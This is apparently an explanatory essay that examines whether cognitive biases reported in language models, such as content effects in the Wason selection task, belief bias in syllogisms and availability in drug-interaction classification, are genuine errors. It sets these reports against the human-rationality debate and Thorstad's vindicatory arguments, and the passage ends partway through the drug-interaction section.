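# Are the cognitive biases reported in language models real? Cases, controls and standards of evidence

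## What it means to call a language model cognitively biased

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a standard of correctness, such as logic, probability theory, accuracy or consistency. Psychologists have collected examples in people since the early 1970s. Someone who has just seen a high number may give a higher estimate of something unrelated, and a patient may accept an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it but refuse it when told that 10% die. Since 2022, many researchers have tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for such biases. These models learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Many of the studies report that the models have the human biases too.

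In discussions of AI, "bias" usually means unfairness to social groups, as when a hiring program marks down women. A model can have a cognitive bias without being unfair in this way. For example, it might misread the odds in a medical test in the same way for every patient, so that its answers are wrong in a predictable direction.

How much to believe the reports depends partly on the experiments and partly on what it means to call a model biased. The philosopher David Thorstad addresses both issues in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). He thinks that many of the alleged biases turn out not to be real when examined closely, but that at least one is. His position is hard to understand without the older argument about bias in humans, so that comes first.

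### Heuristics and their characteristic errors

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman started the catalogue of cognitive biases. In *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974), they proposed that people answer hard questions about probability and quantity with a few mental shortcuts, which they called heuristics. They compared these to the way people see distance. Far-off objects look blurred, so the visual system treats blur as a sign of distance. This usually works, but it leads to predictable mistakes, making things look too far away on a hazy day and too near on a very clear one.

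Their article described three heuristics. In representativeness, people judge how likely a thing is to belong to a class by how much it resembles the class. In availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In adjustment from an anchor, they start from some number and move away from it. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* calls the three "highly economical and usually effective", a description that later summaries of the work tend to omit.

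In one of the experiments, subjects read short personality sketches and gave the probability that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Half of them learned that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how far apart the two groups' answers should be. The odds after reading a sketch equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. That factor is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one divides the first group's odds by the second's, leaving (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.3/0.7), or about 5.44. The odds in the first group should therefore have been more than five times those in the second, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers.

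The subjects had understood the proportions. Without a sketch, they correctly said 0.7 and 0.3. But Tversky and Kahneman also wrote a sketch of "Dick", a man of high ability whom his colleagues liked, that was meant to carry no information about his job. After reading it, the subjects said 0.5 whichever group he came from. Apparently they were judging by resemblance, and Dick resembled an engineer about as much as he resembled a lawyer.

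Almost any single judgment could come from several different mental processes, so psychologists first studied biases as a way to detect which heuristics people were using. Thorstad's PhilArchive manuscript *Cognitive bias in large language models*, written after his 2024 statement, explains that each heuristic has a characteristic error that is both unexpected and specific. Finding that error in the laboratory is therefore some evidence that people were using the heuristic.

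Researchers later came to define and collect biases without tying each one to a heuristic. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) repeated their earlier admission that "the method has become a significant part of the message". The literature on language models inherited this collection of biases without the link to heuristics. Finding a human-looking error in a model does not show that anything like the human shortcut produced it, and often nobody has asked whether it did.

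### The same test on a model

Kahneman and Tversky described a common way to show that some factor affects judgment: vary the factor and hold the right answer constant. The same mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one, and since the mountain has not moved, the air must be doing it. On a language model the method takes two prompts that differ only in the feature under suspicion. An invented example:

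- Control: "My bus ticket is blue. How many pages does a typical paperback novel have?"
- Treatment: "My bus ticket is number 900. How many pages does a typical paperback novel have?"

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the researcher sends each prompt many times and compares the average answers. The number on a bus ticket is unrelated to the length of a novel, so the averages should match. If the treatment answers are higher on average, the model may have an anchoring bias.

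Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz ran some of the first tests of this kind in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023). They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve short scenarios, most of them taken directly from the psychology literature. GPT-3 got six right, and its six mistakes were all ones that people commonly make.

Tversky and Kahneman's hospital problem was one of the six. Subjects are told that a large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15, and must say which records more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The small one does, because small samples stray further from one half. If boys and girls are equally likely, the small hospital has roughly 55 such days a year and the large one 25. Of the 95 students who answered the original question, 53 said the two would be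 about the same, and so did GPT-3. But GPT-3 did better than people on a problem about taxi colours in which most subjects ignore the base rates. When Binz and Schulz analysed its choices between gambles, they found three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had described in people.

Binz and Schulz did not conclude that GPT-3 reasons as people do. The scenarios are famous, so they were probably in its training data, and small changes to the wording produced strange results. In the taxi problem, 15% of the city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When asked for the probability that the cab in the accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. They also garbled the bat-and-ball puzzle to read "The bat costs $1.00 more than the bat", and GPT-3 still gave the usual wrong answer of ten cents for the ball.

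Other early results were mixed. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-3 showed a priming effect and three effects known from research on how people handle numbers, but found no anchoring. GPT-3 is now many generations old, but researchers still test newer models in the same way. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases on 220 scenarios. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, January 2026) ran current families of models through experiments that psychologists and economists first designed to document biases in people.

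### The quarrel over human biases

Research on language models borrows its list of biases from psychology, but psychologists have never agreed that everything on the list is an error. The best-known critic, Gerd Gigerenzer, argued in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) that Kahneman and Tversky worked backwards. A practising statistician looks at the content of a problem and settles on some assumptions before building a model. In his view, Kahneman and Tversky instead chose a convenient statistical rule, wrote a story to fit it, and counted people as wrong when they broke the rule, without asking what the story had led them to assume.

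A broader event is at least as probable as any narrower event it contains, so a person must be at least as likely to die within a year as within a week. Gigerenzer pointed out that a sensible person, asked which is more likely for a patient on the verge of death, may well answer "within a week", because the question hardly makes sense unless it means next week as opposed to the rest of the year. Anyone who scores that answer as a violation of probability theory has misunderstood what the person meant. Gigerenzer also sided with statisticians who doubt that the laws of probability apply to every statement about a single event, as they do to long runs of repeated events. If he is right about that, people can't be called irrational for breaking those laws when they judge a single case.

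He was equally critical of the heuristics, which in his view explain "too little and too much". They explain too little because nobody had specified when or how each one operates, and too much because one of them will fit nearly any result after the fact. For example, representativeness can explain why people ignore base rates, and anchoring on the base rate can explain why they rely on base rates too heavily.

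Kahneman and Tversky thought this a caricature. They counted only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article as involving subjective probabilities, though Gigerenzer counted five of thirteen. Many of the rest were judged against something measurable, such as the actual number of African countries in the United Nations, so an answer could be wrong under any philosophy of probability. They also denied that representativeness was too vague to test. When some subjects rank a list of occupations by how well a person fits the stereotype and others rank the same list by probability, the two rankings are nearly identical.

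The dispute was partly a misunderstanding. In *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, the philosopher Peter Vranas concluded that Gigerenzer never denied that there are right and wrong answers about single cases, but objected that researchers had assumed dogmatically what the standards were. This milder criticism is the one that matters for language models. Under it, a model can have genuine biases, but whoever alleges one has to defend the standard used to identify it.

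In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West in turn called the defenders of human rationality Panglossians, after Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who insists through repeated catastrophes that this is the best of all possible worlds. They called the opposing camp, who think that human reasoning is often bad but can be improved, Meliorists. Thorstad's manuscript quotes a sharper version of the criticism from Kahneman, who wrote in 1981 that the defenders sort all mistakes into "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists".

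Anyone who wants to defend an experimental subject against a charge of irrationality can blame the error on a lapse of attention, limited mental capacity, a wrong standard, or a different reading of the question. A lapse of attention can't explain a mistake that people keep making in the same direction, but the other three explanations are much harder to rule out. A defence of human rationality can therefore be stretched to fit almost any result, as Gigerenzer said the heuristics could be, and the same is true of a defence of language models.

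### Cautious optimism and anti-Panglossian meliorism

Thorstad works from the theory of bounded rationality, which studies how agents with limited time, information and computing power should think. He mostly sides with the defenders but wants to avoid being a Panglossian. In 2024 he set out two attitudes that theorists of bounded rationality take towards human biases, and he extended both to models.

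Thorstad calls the first optimism, or "cautious optimism" in the title of his paper. Optimists hold that many reports of bias reveal more about the researchers than about the people they study. They argue that an alleged bias may not exist, may not be a clear criticism, or may be, as Thorstad puts it, "desirable when viewed in the proper light". Applied to models, this means that many reported biases fall into one of these three groups, and that current models are less biased than the reports suggest. He supported this view with three cases: the influence of background knowledge on reasoning with "if … then" rules, alleged availability bias in sorting descriptions of drug interactions, and alleged anchoring in code generation.

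The other attitude, anti-Panglossian meliorism, is a willingness to accept some well-evidenced biases as "empirically genuine and normatively problematic" and to work on reducing the harmful ones. His example in 2024 was framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses. He conceded that the models showed it and that they should not. The later manuscript no longer examines framing and lists it among the allegations still to assess, though he insists there that defenders of his kind "are not Panglossians".

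The manuscript calls its approach "vindicatory". A vindicatory explanation shows that an answer that looks biased is a reasonable response to the task. Thorstad's main claim about these explanations is that where they clear people of bias, they should clear models at least as well. The argument therefore depends on the explanations working for people, and it gives little reason to clear models to a reader who thinks Gigerenzer lost the argument about human bias.

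He has one argument that might persuade such a reader. If two very different kinds of agent give the same odd answer to a problem, this is some evidence that the problem calls for that answer, since it would be surprising for such different minds to make the same mistake. The argument is attractive for people and octopuses, for example, but weaker for language models, which learned from human writing and could have picked up human mistakes from it.

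### Which standard, and a bias in what?

Thorstad borrows a definition of bias from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, for whom a bias involves "a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". Random slips do not count because they scatter in all directions and so are not systematic. A norm is genuine only if the agent really ought to follow it in that situation.

The word "bias" has other meanings. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson treats bias as a functional kind, identified by the role it plays in a system, whether or not it leads to error. Statisticians use the word for the gap between a predictor's average output and the true value. Bias in this sense can be useful, because the output of a slightly biased predictor sometimes varies less. Thorstad prefers the normative reading because it is what people mean when they claim that language models are cognitively biased.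 Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt, for example, who reported anchoring in programs that write code, defined biases as "systematic patterns of deviation from rational judgment". Evidence for a bias in this sense has to include a reason to think that the judgment was irrational, as well as a demonstration that the output changed.

Johnson also says that a bias can occur in an input, such as a biased belief or an unrepresentative set of training data; in the states and processes that handle the input, which she calls the bias-construct; in the output, which is the judgment itself; or in an action that someone takes because of the judgment. Thorstad's manuscript concentrates on processes and outputs. It leaves out training data because the problems with unrepresentative data are already well known, and actions because few of the reports examine what people do with a model's answer.

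Outputs are easily confused with the processes that produce them. In the bus ticket example, the experimenter sees only page counts. An average of 450 in the treatment condition against 350 in the control would show that the output was skewed, but not that the model began at 900 and adjusted downward, as one theory says people do. Some philosophers doubt that language models reason at all, and Thorstad allows them to read his argument as one about outputs alone. That reading doesn't weaken his argument, because calling an output skewed also requires a standard.

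### Holding a model to a human standard

Thorstad adopts what he calls a surrogate account, on which a model's output is biased if the same output from a human in the same task would be. For example, people who have heard a list of 19 very famous actresses and 20 less famous actors tend to recall more women than men, presumably because the famous names are easier to remember. If that is a bias in people, and a model given the list under similar conditions also answers that there were more women, then the model has the bias too. Much of the technical literature uses this standard without stating it. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, write of bias "functionally resembling cognitive bias", which makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

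The surrogate account is meant to let us call a language model biased even if the model itself is not subject to any norms. One might object that it isn't, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees high is faulty but not called irrational. Many philosophers think that models lack the consciousness, unified agency, voluntary control or understanding that would make them answerable to standards of reason. The account applies those standards to people instead, so calling a model biased means that a person who responded the same way would be biased.

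A more awkward possibility is that models are subject to different norms from people. Judging them by human norms would then be a mistake, like faulting a chess program for moves that would be reckless in a human player, who cannot calculate as deeply. Thorstad replies that this objection is a bigger problem for those who call models biased than for him. If radically different norms apply to models, showing that a model reproduces a human bias gives no reason to think anything is wrong with the model, and there is no point in looking for human biases in machines.

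The reply works because anyone who alleges a familiar human bias in a model has already accepted the human standard and cannot object when Thorstad applies it. But it leaves open whether that standard is the right one. This hardly matters for some tasks, such as estimating the average length of a paperback, where the correct answer is the same for people and models. It matters more where the standard allows for human limits. Someone who has heard 39 names has to rely on memory, whereas a model normally has the whole list in its prompt while it answers. A wrong answer that might be forgivable in a person may therefore be a plain failure of counting in a model. Applying the definition thus depends heavily on what counts as "similar conditions".

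The philosopher Charles Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warns about two mistakes in the other direction. Evaluators may overlook an incidental obstacle that stops a model from showing an ability it has, or dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because it differs from the human way. He recommends adding studies of the model's internal mechanisms to the behavioural tests. The surrogate account does not prevent the first mistake, because a person doing the same task may not face the same obstacle.

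The definition's largest gap concerns errors that no human makes. Read strictly, it could cover them, since a person who regularly put the chance of a black cab at 20% in a city of blue and green cabs would be departing from some norm. In practice, though, it leads researchers to test for the biases in psychology textbooks, which don't include errors like this one. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) found that when models reasoned incorrectly, the mistakes often differed from human biases and included errors of calculation and of fact. It also found that a single model's answers to the same task varied a good deal. Such variation is unreliability, and it counts as bias only if it leans in one direction. But a model could lean consistently in a direction never seen in people, or opposite to the human one, and a study that tests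 only for human biases would count it as unbiased, so finding no human biases in a model is weaker evidence that it is unbiased than it may seem.

### Three questions for any alleged bias

Under these definitions, a report of bias in a model is correct only if the effect is stable, has the alleged cause, and is an error. The bus ticket example illustrates each condition.

If the treatment prompt does raise the estimate, testing whether the effect is stable means replacing the ticket with a cloakroom tag, rewording the sentences, and asking about the weight of a bicycle or the height of a church tower instead of the length of a novel. Sending the original pair of prompts another thousand times would measure precisely how the model responds to one remark about a bus ticket, but would provide almost no evidence about anchoring in general.

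Even if the effect holds up, its cause is still uncertain. Any number in the prompt may raise the estimate, whatever its size, whereas anchoring predicts that a ticket numbered 50 should lower it. The model may also have seen the standard anchoring experiment in its training text and be reproducing the usual result, in which case the finding is real but is about memory. A claim about a process, such as starting from the anchor and adjusting too little, needs evidence of that process as well as of the final number.

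Whether the shift is an error depends on how much evidence the number provides. The number on a bus ticket provides none, so the case for calling the shift an error looks strong. The case would be much weaker if the sentence were "The novel on my desk has 900 pages", because one long novel is slight evidence about the length of novels, and a model that ignored it entirely would also be making a mistake. A critic would then have to show that the model moved too far, which requires knowing how far it should have moved. Someone has to work out what a reasonable reader would make of the prompt and defend the answer, because extra samples can't settle that question.

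## The card selection task: when the standard of correctness is disputed

Psychologists have argued for decades over how a reasonable person should answer a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, showing an ace, a king, a two and a seven. Every card has an ace or a king on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: "If there is an ace on one side, there is a two on the other."

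Only an ace paired with a number other than two would break the rule. The logical answer is to turn the ace, because the number behind it may not be a two, and the seven, because there may be an ace behind it. The king can't break the rule, and neither can the two, since the rule doesn't say that only aces have twos. Hardly anyone gives the logical answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) cites results in which 4% of people chose the ace and the seven, 46% chose the ace and the two, and 33% chose the ace alone.

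People do much better with some familiar rules. For example, the rule might be that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards might show a beer, a soda, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people correctly check the beer and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. Psychologists call this kind of difference a content effect.

### What the Chinchilla experiment found

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, for content effects. They wrote new rules so that the model could not rely on remembered answers. Twelve rules were realistic, such as one that children who are playing games must have finished their homework. Twelve were arbitrary, such as one that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion, and twelve used made-up words. For each possible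 pair of cards, the researchers measured how much the question raised the probability of a sentence naming that pair, and they counted the highest-scoring pair as the model's choice. With six possible pairs, random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

Chinchilla did no better than guessing on the arbitrary and made-up rules, and was right about half the time on the realistic ones. The researchers also reversed the realistic rules, for instance by requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit instead of a parachute, and accuracy fell to chance. Chinchilla usually picked the skydiver, which was correct, but its other choice was often the card that would have been right under the ordinary parachute rule.

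In the *PNAS Nexus* version of *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) added four more models and almost a thousand human participants. Overall, the participants did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. The larger models were generally more accurate than the participants.

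### The case for turning the two

Oaksford and Chater think that people treat the rule as a hypothesis about the world and look for the most informative evidence, so their choices are not failures of logic. Suppose you want to know whether eating tripe makes people sick. It makes sense to ask people who have eaten tripe how they feel, and to ask people who feel sick whether they have eaten tripe. You could also question people who feel well, since a healthy tripe eater would refute the hypothesis. But most healthy people haven't eaten tripe, so you would learn little from them. The sick people correspond to the two card, and the healthy people to the seven.

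Oaksford and Chater quantify this by comparing the hypothesis of dependence, in which every ace has a two behind it, with the hypothesis of independence, in which aces have twos behind them exactly as often as kings do. Suppose that 10% of the cards have an ace, that 10% of the remaining cards have a two, and that the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start.

The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ P log₂ P, summed over the hypotheses. Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit of uncertainty, and certainty gives 0. A card's expected information gain is the 1 bit you start with minus the average uncertainty left after you turn it, weighting each possible hidden side by its probability.

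- **Ace:** Under dependence there is certainly a two behind it, and under independence there is a 10% chance of one. A two therefore turns up with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. By Bayes' rule it raises the probability of dependence to 0.5 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. Any other number refutes dependence and leaves none. The average left is 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24, so the gain is 0.76 bits.
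- **Two:** Under dependence, twos lie behind all the aces (10% of the cards) and a tenth of the kings (another 9%), so the chance of finding an ace is 10/19, or 53%. Under independence it is 10%. An ace raises the probability of dependence to 0.84 and a king lowers it to 0.34. The gain is 0.16 bits.
- **Seven:** Under dependence there is never an ace behind it, and under independence there is one 10% of the time. An ace would refute dependence, but the chance of finding one is only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Otherwise the probability of dependence creeps up from 0.50 to 0.53. The gain is 0.05 bits.
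- **King:** Both hypotheses give the same 10% chance of a two, so the gain is 0.

Turning the two gives about three times as much information as turning the seven, and someone who turns the ace and the two is choosing the most informative pair. But this depends heavily on aces and twos being rare. The table shows the information gain in bits when aces and twos each have a share of 10%, 20% or 50%.

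| Card | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Two | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Seven | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| King | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 20% the seven is already slightly more informative than the two, and at 50% the most informative pair is the logical one. Oaksford and Chater therefore assume that people treat the properties in a rule as rare, and argue that the properties in everyday causal claims usually are. That seems right for the tripe example. It fits Wason's original rule less well, because that rule was about vowels and even numbers, and half of all numbers are even. If a fifth of the cards have vowels and half of the rest have even numbers, turning the even card gives 0.02 bits of information and turning the odd one gives 0.11. People who turn the even card anyway may be following a habit that works well elsewhere, which would excuse their answer without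 making it the best one for those cards.

Evans and Over called the theory itself normatively incorrect, and Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater answered both criticisms in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996). The review *Optimal data selection* describes information gain as a different normative standard from formal logic, so the argument is about which standard applies as well as what people do.

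### Does the defence work for a model?

Thorstad thinks that this explanation, like others of its kind, vindicates models if it vindicates people. *Cognitive bias in large language models* gives two reasons why it may suit models even better. First, critics have long doubted that people can do calculations like these in their heads. Thorstad thinks this is less of a worry for a language model, which is a probabilistic system with a great deal of computing power. Second, it is unclear whether people could do the logical version of the task even if they knew that the experimenter wanted it. Thorstad says Chinchilla can, because its answers moved towards the logical ones after "five rounds of pretraining" on the task.

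This misdescribes the experiment. Dasgupta and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt before the question, and did not train the model any further. The examples helped a good deal with realistic rules, but accuracy on arbitrary and made-up rules stayed low whichever kind of example they used. The ace and king puzzle has an arbitrary rule, so the experiment is poor evidence that Chinchilla could solve it when asked for logic. Lampinen and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that a strong model could reach fairly high accuracy even on arbitrary rules when prompted to reason step by step.

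The point about computing power is also weaker than it looks. A language model is probabilistic in that it assigns probabilities to possible next words, but that doesn't mean it calculates how much each card would reveal about a rule.

Chinchilla's choices are a bigger problem for the defence. Thorstad reports a significant tendency to turn the two, as people do. But Dasgupta and colleagues found that in most conditions the model's mistakes were split fairly evenly between the cards corresponding to the two and the king. The exception was the reversed rules, where the model seemed to be answering the ordinary rule. On Oaksford and Chater's account, turning the king gives no information, however rare or common the aces and twos are, and it is also a mistake by the logical standard. A model that often picks it does badly by both standards, and its chance-level score on arbitrary rules looks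 more like guessing than like good reasoning of another kind.

The comparison with people supports the same conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues found that people more often chose the pair of cards the rule mentions, while models more often included the card in the king's position. They add that this difference depends somewhat on the scoring method, and that some models' errors look more human when scores aren't corrected for each answer's prior probability.

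The wording of the rules makes the defence even harder to sustain. Oaksford and Chater's theory is about testing whether a general claim is true, but the rules given to Chinchilla, even the arbitrary ones, described what the cards "must" have. A parent checking that the children have done their homework before playing games already knows the rule and wants to catch whoever is breaking it. The logical answer is clearly the right one in that case, and Chinchilla still got about half of the realistic problems wrong. A user can also remove the ambiguity by asking for every card that could show the rule to be false, in which case the correct answer is the ace and the seven.

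### Matching the words in the rule

A simpler explanation for choosing the ace and the two is that the rule mentions them. Psychologists call this matching bias. Matching bias would produce the most common human answer without any reasoning about evidence, so we can't tell from that answer alone whether someone is maximising information or matching words.

An experimenter could tell the two accounts apart by stating how common the cards are and by negating the first half of the rule. The table shows which pair of cards each account predicts. "Rare" means that 10% of the cards have an ace and 10% of the cards without an ace have a two. "Common" means that both figures are 50%.

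| Rule and frequencies | Logic | Information gain | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| If ace, then two; rare | Ace, seven | Ace, two | Ace, two |
| If ace, then two; common | Ace, seven | Ace, seven | Ace, two |
| If no ace, then two; common | King, seven | King, seven | Ace, two |

Negating only the second half of the rule would not distinguish the three accounts. With "If there is an ace, there is not a two", the cards to turn are the ace and the two under all three accounts. The Chinchilla experiment did not vary the probabilities. Kirby did so with people in the early 1990s, and Oaksford and Chater disagreed with their critics about whether the theory could explain the results.

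Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did test negated rules, giving 160 problems to nine open-weight models. Half of the problems had rules about what someone must or must not do, and half had arbitrary descriptive rules like the one about aces. When the first half of a descriptive rule was negated, the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, turned the card in the ace's position 87.5% of the time, although the rule no longer applied to that card. OLMo 2 32B did so 50% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 45%. Without the negation, the same models turned the card the rule didn't apply to in 0%, 0% and 7.5% of problems. Matching explains these choices well, but information gain can't, because that theory gives no value to turning such a card.

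The four models in the test that write out their reasoning before answering almost never made this mistake. Three of them got at least 97.5% of the "must" problems right, but only 52.5% to 70% of the descriptive ones. By Abe and colleagues' scoring, even models that reason well had trouble with arbitrary rules.

Some of those errors may be reasonable answers to an incomplete question. The puzzle at the start of this section guaranteed that every card has an ace or a king on one side and a number on the other. Without that guarantee, an ace could be behind the king, which would break the rule, so you would have to turn the king as well. Thorstad's statement of the puzzle has this problem because it allows any card value on either side. The sample prompt that Abe and colleagues print also lacks the guarantee.

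One of their problems has the rule that if a card "does not show a musical note", its opposite side has no word for a feeling. The visible sides are a musical note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast". The official answer is the percent sign and "Sad". But "Fast" is not a musical note either, so read literally, the rule also applies to that card, and there might be a feeling word on the back. Two of the reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, chose the percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", which is wrong by the official key.

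The four reasoning models turned the extra card in 45% to 60% of problems with descriptive rules that had both halves negated. When the first half was not negated, they turned the corresponding card in at most 10% of problems, and a literal reader has no reason to turn it in those cases. But double negatives are confusing, so the models may simply have made mistakes. Adding a sentence to the prompt about what is on each side of the cards would be an easy way to find out.

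Leading commercial models now do very well on the task, at least in English. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that on a modified version, Gemini answered 100% correctly, Claude 98.3%, ChatGPT 84.9% and people 19.0%. In Russian, Gemini and Claude got everything right, but ChatGPT scored 45.3%, slightly below the people tested in that language. ChatGPT's drop of about 40 points suggests that it does not have a stable grasp of the logic.

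These scores weaken Thorstad's suggestion that when two very different kinds of mind give the same answer, their agreement is evidence for it, because the newer models mostly disagree with people. But this disagreement is not strong evidence against the human answer, since the puzzle and its textbook solution are widely available online and the models may have learned the solution there.

### Belief bias

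The standard is much harder to dispute in the other main task that Dasgupta and colleagues used, judging syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion). Suppose that all students read and that some people who read write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be people who are not students. But many people call the argument valid because its conclusion is obviously true. They are less likely to accept an argument of the same form which concludes that some students are professors. This effect is called belief bias. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted around 90% of arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid.

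Chinchilla behaved in much the same way. It called most arguments with believable conclusions valid and most with unbelievable conclusions invalid, and whether the arguments were actually valid had less influence. Lampinen and colleagues found the effect in all five of their models. But when Dasgupta and colleagues gave Chinchilla a list of all the possible conclusions and had it pick the one that followed, it was right 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and believability made little difference. Chinchilla could evidently do some of the logic, but its answers mostly did not reflect this when it was asked directly whether an argument was valid.

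Thorstad defends belief bias by arguing that good inferences should lead to probable conclusions, so confidence in a conclusion ought to affect how we judge an argument for it. He cites the philosopher Ernest Adams, who defines an argument as valid if making its premises probable enough always makes its conclusion probable too. This definition explains why people sensibly reject some arguments that textbook logic accepts. For example, textbook logic lets us infer "If Tweety is a bird and one second old, Tweety can fly" from "If Tweety is a bird, Tweety can fly", but nobody finds that inference persuasive.

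But Adams's definition does not justify belief bias. It requires the premises to support the conclusion under every assignment of probabilities, including those on which the conclusion starts out improbable. Whether the reader believes the conclusion is therefore irrelevant, as it is in textbook logic. The essay argument is invalid under both definitions. A model might reasonably consider believability if someone asked whether an argument was convincing. But people often ask whether a conclusion follows from the premises because they don't yet know whether to believe it, and an answer that relies on its plausibility doesn't help them.

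Belief bias persists in some recent models and has almost disappeared in others. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared the accuracy of 14 models when logic and intuition agreed and when they conflicted. Twelve models were more accurate when logic and intuition agreed, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. The gap was 46.9 points for the small Llama 3.2 3B but only 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking reasons before answering but still had a large gap, with 86.3% right when logic and intuition agreed and 58.3% when they conflicted. The effect is not limited to syllogisms. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence of it across various rules of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

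Work by Kim and colleagues, described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), also offers some evidence about the cause. They traced the parts of language models that handle syllogisms and found reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content. But these were entangled with the models' knowledge of the world, as one would expect if beliefs about the conclusion were interfering with the logic. The UFAL-CUNI system avoids the problem by having a language model translate each argument into formal notation, which a theorem prover then checks for validity. The prover is a program that applies logical rules mechanically and has no information about whether the conclusion is believable.

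## Drug interactions: what an unbiased guess would look like

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall, but Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973) showed that other influences on memory lead to predictable errors. Lin and Ng's *Mind the Biases* (2023) reported a similar error in a language model that sorts descriptions of drug interactions. Whether the model actually erred depends on how it should guess when it has almost no information.

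### Ease of recall and content of recall

In the experiment with the lists of famous and less famous names, subjects recalled about 50% more of the famous ones. They may have based their judgments on how easy those names felt to recall, or on noticing that most of the names they had recalled belonged to one sex. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, pointed out that the experiment can't separate these explanations, and designed one that could.

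Researchers asked 40 students to describe either six or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively or, for about half of the students, unassertively. The students then rated their own assertiveness. Most people can think of six occasions easily but struggle to reach 12. Anyone judging by content should feel more assertive after listing 12 assertive occasions than after listing six, but the students who listed 12 rated themselves 5.2 out of 10 on average, against 6.3 for those who listed six. Students who listed unassertive behaviour showed the opposite pattern. The result was only marginally significant, but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern. In a third, the researchers led people to blame the difficulty on distracting music. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) report that these people went by how much they had recalled, and rated themselves as more assertive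 after 12 examples than after six.

Relying on the content of what one recalls is often sensible. A doctor who remembers many patients with a side effect has some evidence that it is common. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad argues that this kind of availability becomes a bias only when someone misuses the information, for example by treating an unrepresentative sample as representative. Lin and Ng's experiment concerns what a model learned from its training data and does not measure ease of recall, so to establish a bias it would have to show that the model misused what it learned.

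### The experiment

Lin and Ng used a dataset of sentences from medical abstracts and a drug database, each with two drugs marked. The task is to say what the sentence reports about the pair. The answer is "negative", meaning no interaction, in 85.2% of cases. The other labels are an effect (6.2%), a mechanism (4.9%), advice about taking the drugs together (3.1%) and an unspecified interaction (0.6%). Lin and Ng trained copies of a language model on between 10 and 25,296 of these examples.

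They then replaced the medical terms in 100 sentences, 20 from each class, with "N/A". They reasoned that an unbiased model with no content to work from should guess at random, giving each of the five labels 20% of the time. They defined a label's availability bias score as the distance between 20% and the percentage of sentences the model gave that label. If the model called every sentence "negative", that label would score 80, the maximum.

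Averaged over three runs, the scores for "negative" were 26.3 after 10 training examples, 77.7 after 100, 39.7 after 1,000, 47.0 after 10,000 and 52.0 after all 25,296. Thorstad reports these figures correctly but says the model was GPT-3. It was BERT-base, a much smaller and older model from Google. The trained models Lin and Ng released are also BERT models, and they used GPT-3 only to write paraphrases for a separate experiment on framing.

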